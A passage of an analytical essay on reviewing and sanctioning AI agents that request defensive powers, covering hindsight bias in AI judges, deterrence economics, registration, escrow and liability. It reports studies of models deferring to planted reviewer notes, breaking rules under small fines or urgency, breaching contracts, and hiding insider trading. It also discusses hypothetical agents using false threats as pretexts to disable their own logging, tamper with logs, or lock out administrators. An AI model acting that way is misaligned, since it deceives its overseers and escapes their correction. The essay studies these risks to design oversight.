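Sanchirico also applies his argument to the Duluth experiment. The city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so students at the trial could reasonably have assumed that the city knew more about the danger than the witnesses told them. He also warns that people may give outcomes too little weight as legitimate evidence. If so, removing the bias could make their verdicts worse. Nobody has measured how much of the 34-point gap between the hearing and the ordinary trial came from sound reasoning.

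### AI reviewers

A company that receives many requests may use a language model to do much of the reviewing. Recent experiments suggest that these models can be less prone than people to classic hindsight bias, but easily influenced by someone else's verdict.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested hindsight in 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after learning that it had occurred. The main test covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. When told to set the known outcome aside, all of them gave slightly lower estimates than they had without knowing it, the opposite of hindsight bias. Without that instruction, the estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 for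 the higher setting of Flash. Both changes were below five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest change of interest.

These models were estimating probabilities, not assigning blame. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which language models judged legal responsibility and showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. The models in that study were older, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from newer training or an easier question.

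Nakayashiki's own experiment examines what a model learns from bad luck. In 256 invented office tasks, an agent could use either of two tools. The better one had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A model read about a single run, which had succeeded or failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh copy of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the previous run.

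After the better tool failed by chance, the fresh copies that had the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for those that had an irrelevant note. The 11.6% is an average across 11 models, which varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake, while Qwen 3.8 Max made it in 39.1% of cases. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent of each other. A lucky success with the worse tool barely affected the next choice.

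An AI reviewer that keeps notes on past cases could turn an honest false alarm into a rule against trusting that kind of alarm. When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to base its notes on what was known before the decision, mistaken choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. They fell to 3.1% with a different instruction that used the same wording after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change.

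In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied how an earlier verdict affects four language models acting as judges. The judges could run code and query databases to check whether another agent had completed its task. The researchers recorded each judge's normal verdict, then added a sentence saying that a "domain expert" had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Across five sets of tasks, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as they should, but still ruled that the agent had failed.

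For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, most harmful changes came after the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion in its own words, but then deferred to the note. Both models also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations. On four of the five sets, a note was more likely to make a judge condemn good work than approve bad work. A false alarm could therefore be especially dangerous for an honest agent if someone has already labelled it an overreaction.

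Brown and colleagues tried to protect Sonnet 4.6 by warning it that earlier reviews might be unreliable. The share of correct verdicts that the reviews overturned fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of wrong verdicts that they corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%, so Brown and colleagues argue against simply hiding earlier reviews from the judge. The warning still looks worthwhile for a fairly accurate judge. If a judge is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a review contradicts every verdict, the reviews would overturn about 14 correct verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones without the warning. With it, they would overturn 4 and correct about 2.

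Warnings do not always help. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), earlier scores pulled a model's new scores toward them. The researchers tested a warning and step-by-step reasoning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

A company also can't rely on an AI reviewer's written reasons to show what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that models changed their verdicts when a label gave an answer a more recent date or a more trusted source, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label. The company can check more directly by giving the reviewer the same record twice, once with a note that there was an intruder and once with a note that there wasn't. If the reviewer's verdict on the agent's honesty changes with the note, knowing the outcome is influencing its judgment.

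### Keeping the outcome out of the verdict

Any fair review is based on the record at the time of the grant, but that record isn't enough by itself. The students in the Duluth trials heard nearly the same testimony as the students at the hearing and still reached a different conclusion. A reviewer with a complete record has little legitimate reason to use the outcome, but may still use it.

An estimate of the danger made before the outcome was known can help reduce the distortion. Kneer and Skoczeń compared three remedies: having people estimate the probability of harm before learning the outcome, having them consider other possible outcomes, and giving them an expert's statement of how likely the harm had been beforehand. The expert's statement worked best, and the other two helped only somewhat. For the network agent, a separate program could read the same logs at three o'clock and store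 its own estimate where the agent can't change it.

The company can also hide the outcome from the reviewer. Lawyers have suggested that jurors in negligence trials not learn about the harm until they have decided whether the defendant was careless. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that jurors would still guess that there had been an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. In mock trials that Peters cites, defendants won more often when jurors decided liability before hearing about the damages, though the plaintiffs who did win received more money. German judges can't avoid learning the outcome, since criminal negligence there requires that harm occurred. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest hiding the outcome from expert witnesses instead.

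A company can keep reviewers from guessing the outcome by reviewing every grant or a random sample, so that a review request doesn't suggest that anything went wrong. The outcome is harder to hide from human staff if the whole office knows that the payroll server was down, whereas a fresh copy of a language model starts without that information.

A company could also give a separate panel the evidence from three o'clock and ask what its members would have done, without telling them what the agent did or what happened next. The students at the Duluth hearing had roughly this task. If most of the panel would have disconnected the server, it is hard to call the agent's decision unreasonable. But the panel can't judge the agent's sincerity, because it never sees what the agent did. The method also takes several people's time, so a company would probably keep it for serious or disputed cases.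 A panel of AI models would cost less, but if they all came from the same developer as the agent, they might share its mistakes.

Comparing a failure with similar alarms shows how unusual it is. If six of the agent's last 40 alarms about logins from two countries were false, one more false alarm should not surprise anyone. Software should choose the comparison cases using only what was known at three o'clock, because a reviewer who already knows that the alarm was false may remember the other false ones and think of those as similar. The counts can also be wrong, since a company may have recorded a successful defence as a false alarm because nothing was stolen.

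An AI reviewer may need totals from past cases rather than the individual case files. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes pulled a model's decision in opposite directions. The files could therefore sway the reviewer in ways that have little to do with the case it is judging.

### A blinded review of the payroll alarm

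Suppose the network agent sees one account log in from two countries within four minutes, obtains authority over the payroll server and disconnects it. By nine o'clock, the security staff have found that the employee's phone was routing its traffic through a foreign network. There was no intruder, and disconnecting the server has delayed the salaries.

The security staff reconnect the server and end the agent's authority immediately, since neither step requires judging whether the agent was honest. They also record the alarm as false to keep the count of similar alarms accurate. Meanwhile, software sends an engineer who was not involved a file with the login records, the agent's request, its permissions and the independent estimate from three o'clock. The engineer also receives files from three other nights, and none of the files includes the outcome.

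The log of the agent's actions can reveal the outcome. If the agent checked the employee's phone records at 3:10 and found the explanation, an engineer who reads the whole log will know that explanation before she judges the decision to disconnect. The software should therefore show her the log in stages and have her record a judgment of each action before she sees the next part.

From the login records and the 34 real alarms out of 40, she puts the chance of an intruder at 85%. As in the earlier example, the loss is 100 from waiting and 400 from a needless defence, so acting was justified above 80%, and she finds the agent's decision reasonable. A colleague who knew that the alarm was false might have put the chance at 75%, only ten points lower, and condemned the decision.

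She also compares each action with the stated purpose. If the agent had also disconnected the logging machine, she would ask for an investigation into the agent's motive, whether or not there had been an intruder. The blinding would then keep the company from excusing a pretext just because the threat was real.

After the reviewer signs her verdict, the software shows her the outcome. She can still change the verdict, but she must cite information the agent had or could have checked at the time, such as a note in its files that this employee often worked through a foreign network. The company keeps both versions. If its reviewers nearly always become harsher after learning of a false alarm and more lenient after learning of a real intrusion, and rarely cite new evidence from the record, the company should rely on the verdicts they signed before learning the outcome.

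## Can consequences deter an AI agent from false claims of threat?

Suppose the reviewer of the payroll alarm instead concludes that there was an intruder, but that the network agent used the emergency as a pretext to disconnect the machine that logs its own activity. The company now has to choose a consequence, and it wants one that will also discourage future pretexts. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that someone who considers breaking the law weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment, and this became the standard account of how punishment deters. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models.

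### When a pretext does not pay

Let G be the agent's gain from a pretext, q the probability that a reviewer finds it out, and S the sanction that follows. The pretext does not pay if

qS > G

If G is 10 and q is 0.5, S must exceed 20. If reviewers find only one pretext in twenty, q is 0.05 and S must exceed 200. A low q is realistic when the agent exploits a genuine intrusion, because the agent's purpose is then hard to establish.

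The formula assumes that the agent keeps its gain even if a reviewer catches it. If the company can take the gain back, for example by cancelling every key the agent issued, the agent profits only from pretexts that nobody discovers. The condition becomes qS > (1 − q)G, and with q at 0.5 a sanction above 10 is enough. But with q at 0.05, S must exceed 190, so taking back the gain does little to deter an agent that expects to escape notice.

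This reasoning holds only if the agent has a goal that the sanction would set back, knows that the sanction exists, estimates q and S roughly right, and compares them with G before it acts. The agent must also give weight to what happens after the current task, perhaps to another copy of itself. An agent that has convinced itself that its claim is true will misjudge q because it doesn't think it has a pretext to hide. Claude Mythos 5 may have been in that position when it insisted that a real programmer was simulated.

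q also depends on how hard the reviewers look, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that severe penalties can make them look less. In their model, a "solver" produces answers and an auditor decides whether to check each one, which takes effort. If heavy penalties keep the solver honest, checks rarely find anything, so the auditor makes fewer of them. In equilibrium, the auditor checks just often enough that the expected penalty for cheating equals the gain. With a gain of 10, the auditor checks half the time if the penalty is 20 and a quarter of the time if it is 40.

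The solver cheats equally often in both cases, because at the balance point its cheating rate depends only on the auditor's gains and losses. Suppose the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 2 on each check, and loses another 2 if it makes a false accusation. The solver then cheats in a third of cases, whatever the penalty. Halving the loss from a check reduces this to a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues add that the balance is generally unstable and that trained models may never reach it. Still, the model gives a company a reason to set the review rate by rule rather than leave it to reviewers who have grown used to finding nothing.

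### What the company can do to the agent, and who bears it

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four remedies that people expect when a public service fails them: correcting the error, compensating for the harm, sanctioning those responsible and preventing a repetition. Only the sanction has to be something its target dislikes in order to work. Reconnecting the logging machine, for example, corrects the error whatever the agent thinks of it.

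Consequences can reduce false claims of threat in three ways. Deterrence works on an agent that anticipates the sanction and decides not to make the claim. Correction changes the agent so that it no longer tends to make false claims. Incapacitation takes away its means of acting on them. Deterrence fails on an agent that never thinks about punishment, but the company can still correct that agent or take away its powers.

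| Consequence | Who bears it | How it could change later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the capability | The agent, and the company that loses a defender | Removes the means; deters an agent that expects to want the power again |
| Narrower future grants | The agent, and the company to a lesser degree | Limits the harm from the next pretext; deters in the same way |
| Retraining | Whoever pays for it; later versions of the agent | Makes the model less likely to produce pretexts |
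| Withdrawal of the model | The vendor and its customers | Stops every copy the vendor controls |
| Forfeited funds | Whoever put up the money | Gives that party a reason to prevent pretexts |
| Liability | The developer or operator | Gives people a reason to test, restrict or retrain the agent |

Taking the capability away is the simplest response, and the permission system can enforce it even if the agent doesn't remember the verdict. It would deter the agent only if someone told it about the rule, since a language model usually starts a new task without remembering the last one. The company also loses value by withdrawing the capability. In the earlier example, a wide grant was worth 50 per request on average and a narrow one 31. If the agent's other claims remain as reliable as before, the company loses 50 per request by refusing all grants and only 19 by narrowing them.

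Narrowing is therefore a more credible threat. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that trade with one another, in which a low score makes an agent less likely to win valuable transactions.

Retraining can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not fear punishment. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. They trained a small coding system in which one model wrote programs and another checked them, and they adjusted the rewards for both during training. This cut false answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. But software can run a program to see whether it works, and there is no comparable test for whether a claim of threat is a pretext. If a company retrains a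 model on reviewers' verdicts about such claims, the reviewers' mistakes will become part of the training.

Withdrawing a model goes further because it stops the agent for every customer. That may be right if the fault lies in the model itself, but the replacement may come from the same training process and share the fault. Other customers also lose an agent that may never have misled them.

After any of these measures, the company may see fewer false claims without knowing why. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) studied a similar problem with language models that learned to trade or set prices by trial and error. After training, some models followed fixed habits while others were deterred by what their rivals would do, and the researchers could not tell from the market outcome alone whether anything was enforcing it. They therefore forced a deviation in copies of the market and watched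 the response. A company could run a similar test by telling a copy of the network agent, in a simulation, that nobody will review its claims this week. If the false claims return, the measures deterred the agent but did not change its inclination to make them.

Language models may not respond to punishment as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed to a common fund and could then pay to penalise each other. The option to punish slightly lowered their contributions. In some models, agents who gave more also received more punishment, although one larger model mostly punished those who gave little. The software counted unreadable replies as decisions not to punish, which makes the result less certain.

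### A small fine and twelve purchasing agents

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests deterrence more directly. Twelve language models played Penny, a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system that was told to keep costs down. An employee asked Penny to choose one of five suppliers for printer toner. Three suppliers had no environmental certificate and charged $2,800 to $3,100. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered more slowly and had lower quality.

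Penny's instructions also mentioned an environmental regulation. One version commanded that purchases over $1,000 "use ISO 14001 certified vendors", another only stated that a regulation covered such purchases, and another said compliance was optional. Okamoto and colleagues combined each version with four levels of enforcement and ran each combination 25 times per model. At the lowest level, the instructions mentioned no penalty. At the next, they said an audit was unlikely but possible and the fine was $2,400. At the highest, they said an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

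By Becker's reasoning, the small fine should not deter anyone. Using the cheapest uncertified supplier saves $2,400, while the expected fine is $480 if "unlikely" means about 20%, as Okamoto and colleagues assume. The large fine has an expected cost of $5,760, so it should deter easily.

The table gives the percentage of choices that complied, for eight of the models:

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Statement, no fine | Statement, small fine |
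|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 or more |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 84 or more |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

When the instructions commanded models to follow the regulation, mentioning the small fine lowered compliance in seven of the twelve. The drop was large in only three: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B (from 100% to 48%) and GLM 4.7 Flash (from 83% to 62%). The other four fell by 4 to 12 points, which could be chance with 25 attempts each. Five models stayed at 100%, although the paper's introduction describes a substantial drop across all models. When the instructions only stated that the regulation existed, the small fine lowered compliance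 more, and even Grok, which had never disobeyed the command, almost stopped complying.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of permission to be late. Gemini behaved much as if it also treated the fine as a price. It always obeyed the command when the instructions mentioned no fine, usually disobeyed when the fine was small, and always obeyed when enforcement was strong.

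A simpler explanation, consistent with Becker's account, is that the notice about the small fine may lower the model's estimate of qS. A model that knows only what the law requires may assume that the penalty is serious, whereas a model that reads the notice learns that the fine is small and audits are rare. The main experiment raised the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, a company can weaken a rule by attaching a modest penalty to it.

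The fine applied to the company rather than the agent, and the company also kept the savings. A model that ignored the regulation may have believed it was doing its job by spending less. The experiment is good evidence of how models weigh a rule against an employer's costs, but only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a sanction on themselves. It also involved no false claims, since Penny never had to invent a reason for anything.

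Deterring the network agent may be difficult. The agent has to know about a sanction to be deterred by it, but if the company tells it that a false claim of threat means a week without the capability, it might treat that as an acceptable exchange for making the claim. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend phrasing the rule as a command and leaving out the figures. The company could forbid false claims outright and let the permission system apply the penalties without announcing what they are.

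News of actual enforcement raised compliance more than a description of the penalty did. When the instructions added that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two models. A company could similarly try telling its agents about real cases in which a reviewer uncovered a pretext.

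Urgency is a more serious problem for an agent that handles emergencies. When the employee mentioned a pressing deadline, with the regulation merely stated and the fine small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. A strict instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked returned Qwen to 100% compliance, but the other eleven models reached only 0% to 45%. An agent that believes an intruder is copying files has a stronger reason to hurry than one buying toner, so the threat of a sanction may well have the least effect when the company most needs it.

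In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, usually with an excuse for overriding it. In the rest, it recommended an uncertified supplier without mentioning the rule. These silent cases made up 7.4% of Mistral Small's violations and 1.6% of Llama's, although both models were among the more compliant. A reviewer who reads the stated reasoning would find most violations of the regulation, but nothing in the experiment gave the agents a reason to hide them.

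### When the agent pays for its own breach

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that had their own returns at stake. The agents, running on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the customer or supplier in simulated contracts, such as one for catering, and were instructed to maximise those returns. They broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games when their partner kept to it, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once it had received everything.

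One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. It then stopped, reasoning that it would lose less by forfeiting the payments than by making the deliveries, so the forfeit was too small to deter it. Its reasoning matches Becker's calculation almost exactly, which suggests that current models can follow the logic of deterrence when their task is to earn money.

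When Sajja and colleagues prohibited breaches or told the agents that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The second instruction is more relevant here, because an agent that expects to ask for a defensive capability many times could have a similar reason to keep its claims honest. But the agents in the study had a stated goal and visible accounts. A company seldom knows what a deceptive agent wants, so it can't be sure the agent would care about losing future grants.

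### Copies and registered identity

A person who loses a professional licence can't easily become someone else. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) observes that an AI agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failing company dissolve it and open another to escape its debts. If the network agent loses its authority as "Agent 12" and reappears as "Agent 31", its record no longer limits what it can get. This can also happen without the agent trying, when an administrator installs a fresh copy of the same model.

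Leibo and colleagues describe registration schemes that would make it harder for AI agents and their operators to escape a bad record. A registrar would link each agent to its software, the person who operates it, and a lasting identifier that it can't transfer. Model suppliers could check agents' credentials against a list of sanctioned agents and refuse service to those on it. Operators with a bad record might be able to register new agents only on probation. Agents could also inherit a reputation from the agents that created them, so a copy would not start with a clean record.

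Inside one company this is fairly easy, since the company issues all the credentials. It should attach the record to the model version and its instructions as well as the individual agent, because if the model's training produced the pretext, every copy may use it again. However, punishing every copy may penalize some that behaved well under different instructions.

Outside the company, the scheme works only where other firms refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering each agent to an identifiable person or organisation and having software check its permissions each time it acts. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. An agent running on unregistered hardware could still act, though it might have trouble buying services or opening accounts.

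### An agent too powerful to punish

A sanction also requires someone able to carry it out. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes Magna Carta as his model. The 1215 charter let 25 barons demand redress from the English king and use force if he refused. Kun holds that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", and he worries that AI may become powerful enough to evade accountability.

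The defensive power an agent requests may protect it from punishment. Suppose the agent gains G from a false claim, the company detects the pretext with probability q, and it can then still impose a sanction of size S with probability r. The sanction deters the agent only if qrS > G. If G is 10 and q is 0.5, S must exceed 20 when the company can always impose the sanction, but 80 when r is 0.25. If the agent has replaced every administrator's password and nobody has another way in, r is zero and no sanction is large enough. A wider grant can therefore raise the gain from a pretext while lowering the chance of punishment.

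Registration and larger penalties don't change this. Keeping r high requires a means of revocation that the agent can't interfere with, so the threat of consequences depends on limits to the agent's power and can't replace them.

### Could the threat of retraining reward concealment?

A pretext doesn't benefit the agent when q or S is high enough, so an agent that wants to use one can benefit from lowering q. It might write less in its chain of thought, choose actions with an innocent explanation, or tamper with the log. Retraining may also lower q even if the agent plans nothing, because the company can penalise only the pretexts its reviewers detect, which may favour versions of the model whose pretexts they miss. An agent that expects retraining to change its goals also has a reason to hide them.

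Some evidence suggests that pressure changes what models disclose. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post in a simulated market. In the high-pressure version, where an agent had to meet a financial target to stay in the market, the models chose harmful memes almost 15 percentage points more often on average. In nine of the ten models, the share of harmful choices that came with any mention of harm or risk also fell. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 100% to 43%.

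Sakib and colleagues also had three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves. Mentions of harm rose by 12.6 points on average, but harmful choices also rose by 9.1 points. Having a personal stake seems to have made the models less candid without making them behave worse, which is worrying for a company that relies on stated reasons to find pretexts.

The experiment included no threat of retraining, and it detected mentions of harm by searching for words on a fixed list. A model that omits those words may be hiding the harm or just writing about something else. The rate of harmful choices also stayed high in the rounds after moderators removed a meme, which Sakib and colleagues interpret as a failure of deterrence. That may partly reflect which agents have memes removed, since agents already inclined to post harmful memes will have more of them taken down.

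An older case comes closer to deliberate concealment. Okamoto and colleagues recount that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 handle trades under pressure from its manager. GPT-4 made an illegal trade on inside information, then hid its reasons when it reported back. Strong prohibitions reduced the deception but did not eliminate it.

A company can encourage honesty by reducing the sanction for an agent that admits a pretext before anyone finds it. Suppose the full sanction S is 30, the reduced sanction is 5, and the chance of detection q is 0.5. An agent that stays silent expects to lose 15, so it does better to confess. But if it gained 10 from the pretext and can keep it, confessing leaves it 5 ahead, while staying silent would leave it 5 behind on average. The reduction should therefore apply only if the agent also gives back what it gained. This still assumes an agent that calculates,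 and it doesn't help when the gain is information that the agent can't unlearn.

Retraining is safer if the company doesn't train on all of its evidence. If it trains the model on verdicts from one kind of check, it can use another kind, such as replays with the threat removed, to see whether the pretexts have stopped or only become harder to spot. Training on the replays too would make them less useful as an independent test.

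### Money in escrow

Most of these difficulties come from trying to make the agent care about consequences. Escrow is meant to ensure that somebody has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues base their version on Roman law, which let a slave's owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for the slave to do business with, and limited the owner's liability to the value of that fund. Similarly, an AI agent could be required to have registered capital or insurance before it may act, and it would lose some of that money if it were found to have committed misconduct.

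Escrow guarantees that some money is available even if the operator later disappears or refuses to pay. Its effect on behaviour depends on whose money it is. If a vendor loses a $100,000 deposit when its agent's claim of threat is proven to be a pretext, the vendor has a reason to prevent another false claim. The loss doesn't deter the agent unless its task includes protecting the deposit. If the harm is $400,000 and liability is capped at the deposit, someone else must bear the remaining $300,000.

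Salib and Goldstein, whom Leibo and colleagues cite, would go further and let AI systems own property, arguing that systems without it have nothing to lose. This could make Becker's condition apply to the agent directly, particularly if it had to pay for its own computing. It would also give an agent under suspicion its own resources and a reason to protect them. The results from *MemeEconomy* are mild evidence against the proposal, since a personal stake seems to have made the models less candid.

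### Liability for the operator or developer

Companies fit Becker's assumptions much better than software does. They have money, keep records, take legal advice and expect to be in business next year. Suppose a vendor could spend $200,000 a year on testing that would cut the proven pretexts among its customers from five to one. If each pretext costs the vendor $60,000 under its contracts, testing saves $240,000, which is more than it costs. At $40,000 each, testing saves only $160,000, and the vendor might treat the penalty as a price and pay it instead.

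A liable vendor still has an incentive to conceal evidence, because it gains if customers cannot prove that the agent's claim of threat was a pretext. The customer should therefore hold the record from the time the agent receives the defensive capability, and should not depend on the vendor to interpret it.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that operator liability is enough. An owner can argue that it neither controlled nor foresaw a particular decision, and an agent may outlive its owner or have no identifiable owner. For such agents, they suggest treating the agent itself as the defendant, as maritime law treats a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owners don't appear. A court could seize an agent's funds or revoke its registration. Such penalties would stop the agent from doing business in the regulated economy and might partly compensate its victims, but they would deter only an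 agent that valued what it would lose.

Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions, so Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't call the resulting harm unforeseeable merely because it couldn't predict the details. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Whether deployers should face strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, remains open. They warn that without ways to trace and insure the risk, such a rule could keep companies from using agents at all.

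Courts are beginning to consider what developers owe the public. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case concerns the company's precautions, so a court could decide it without settling what any agent intended.

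Internal losses are simpler to handle because the network agent's company is both operator and victim, so no one needs to make it liable for its own downtime. Its employees can complain about late salaries, and it can try to recover the cost from the vendor if the contract allows. The company should settle the contract before the first emergency, including what counts as proof that the agent's claim of threat was a pretext, because the vendor will have little reason to agree to generous terms afterward.

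## Does the prospect of review silence honest agents?

A sanction meant for pretexts will sometimes punish an honest agent. Suppose the network agent sees one account log in from two countries but expects that a reviewer may mistake a false alarm for a lie. It might say nothing and leave any intruder alone until morning. This loss of legitimate conduct is called a chilling effect, and it is hard to notice because an agent that keeps quiet makes no request for anyone to review.

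### The largest sanction an honest agent will risk

Let B be the value the agent places on acting against a threat, e the probability that a reviewer wrongly condemns it for doing so, and S the sanction. The honest agent keeps quiet if

eS > B

With B at 5 and e at 0.1, the sanction must stay below 50. In the earlier example, deterring a pretext required a sanction above 20, because the agent stood to gain 10 and reviewers caught half of all pretexts. Any sanction between 20 and 50 therefore deters the pretext without silencing the honest agent. If biased review raises e to 0.3, however, the ceiling falls to about 17, which is too low to deter the pretext.

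In general, a workable range of sanctions exists only if e/q is smaller than B/G, where q is the chance of catching a pretext and G is the agent's gain from it. Here B/G is 0.5, so reviewers must be more than twice as likely to condemn a pretext as an honest claim. If they aren't, changing the size of the sanction won't help. Unless the gain is information, the company could still take it back, which lowers the minimum sanction from 20 to 10 and reopens a range from 10 to 17 even under biased review.

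### Png and Kaplow on legal error

The economist Ivan Png worked out in 1986 how mistaken verdicts affect deterrence, and Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, credit him as the first to show that wrongful convictions weaken it. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the reasoning. A wrongful acquittal makes crime pay better, and a wrongful conviction makes honesty pay worse. Both narrow the gap between the two. If m is the chance that an offender escapes, a person who cares only about average gains and losses obeys the law when

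S > G/(1 − e − m)

If G is 10 and m is 0.5, the sanction must exceed 20 when reviewers never condemn the innocent (e = 0), 25 when e is 0.1, and 50 when e is 0.3. Wrongful findings can therefore raise the minimum sanction as well as lower the maximum.

Whether wrongful convictions raise the floor depends on what the agent would do instead. Lando objects to Png's result on the grounds that someone who decides not to rob a bank can't be convicted of that robbery, because it never happened, though the police might still blame them for somebody else's. Likewise, an agent that decides not to invent an intruder makes no claim to review, so the floor stays at 20. The floor rises to 25 when there is a real intruder and the agent is choosing between an honest defence and one that also cuts off the logging machine, because a reviewer will examine either defence.

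Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory in a laboratory, where participants could steal from one another under varying risks of error. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, but wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so the results don't show that people have a special aversion to unjust punishment.

Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, summarise Png's solution as a penalty combined with a subsidy. Suppose the company gave the agent something worth 5 for every claim, honest or not. Under biased review, the highest penalty that still permits honest claims would rise from 17 to 33, and the lowest penalty that deters pretexts would rise from 20 to 30. The range between 30 and 33 is too narrow to rely on when nobody can measure the quantities precisely, and the subsidy would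 work only if the agent valued it.

In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Louis Kaplow examines how much proof a court should require when the fear of mistaken punishment can deter people from useful acts. In his simpler model, people choose only between a harmful act and a harmless alternative, and the best standard of proof maximises the difference between the chance of punishing the guilty and the chance of punishing the innocent. When some people are deciding whether to do something useful that a court might mistake for an offence, the best standard depends on much more, including how harmful the offence is and how often the useful opportunities arise.

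Suppose accepting weaker proof would deter two more pretexts a year, each doing the company 400 of harm, but would silence ten honest alarms worth 100 each. The company would prevent 800 of harm but lose 1,000. If weaker proof silenced only three honest alarms, accepting it would be worthwhile. A rule based only on whether a pretext is more likely than not doesn't account for these stakes. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares such a rule to operating on every patient who is more than 50% likely to be ill, whatever the illness or the operation.

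His model probably understates the problem for defensive agents because it assumes that a useful act benefits only the person who does it. The network agent may value stopping an intruder at 5 when the intruder would cost the company 100, so it will stay silent to avoid a risk that the company would want it to take.

### Defensive medicine

Kaplow's examples of chilling include doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits. He cites a survey by David Studdert and colleagues of Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of being sued, such as obstetrics and neurosurgery. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered tests, procedures or referrals to protect themselves. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their work, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with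 complex problems.

These doctors were describing their own behaviour during a dispute over insurance costs, and they had an interest in showing that lawsuits do harm. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a better comparison in the American military, where active-duty patients could not sue over treatment in military hospitals but their families could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced the intensity of hospital care by about 5%, without measurably worse results for patients. This suggests that defensive medicine is real, though perhaps on a smaller scale than the survey implies. But it is stronger evidence about unnecessary care than about doctors turning patients away.

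Fear of blame can produce too much action as well as too little. A worried doctor orders extra scans because many patients might sue over a missed tumour, while few sue over an unnecessary scan. If the company reviews only the network agent's requests for power, the agent has the opposite incentive, because it can avoid all blame by never making a request.

### What the law does to protect honest mistakes

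Company directors also make risky decisions that others judge later. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing bad faith, gross negligence or a conflict of interest.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The following year, the state let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, which is close to penalising deception but not mistakes.

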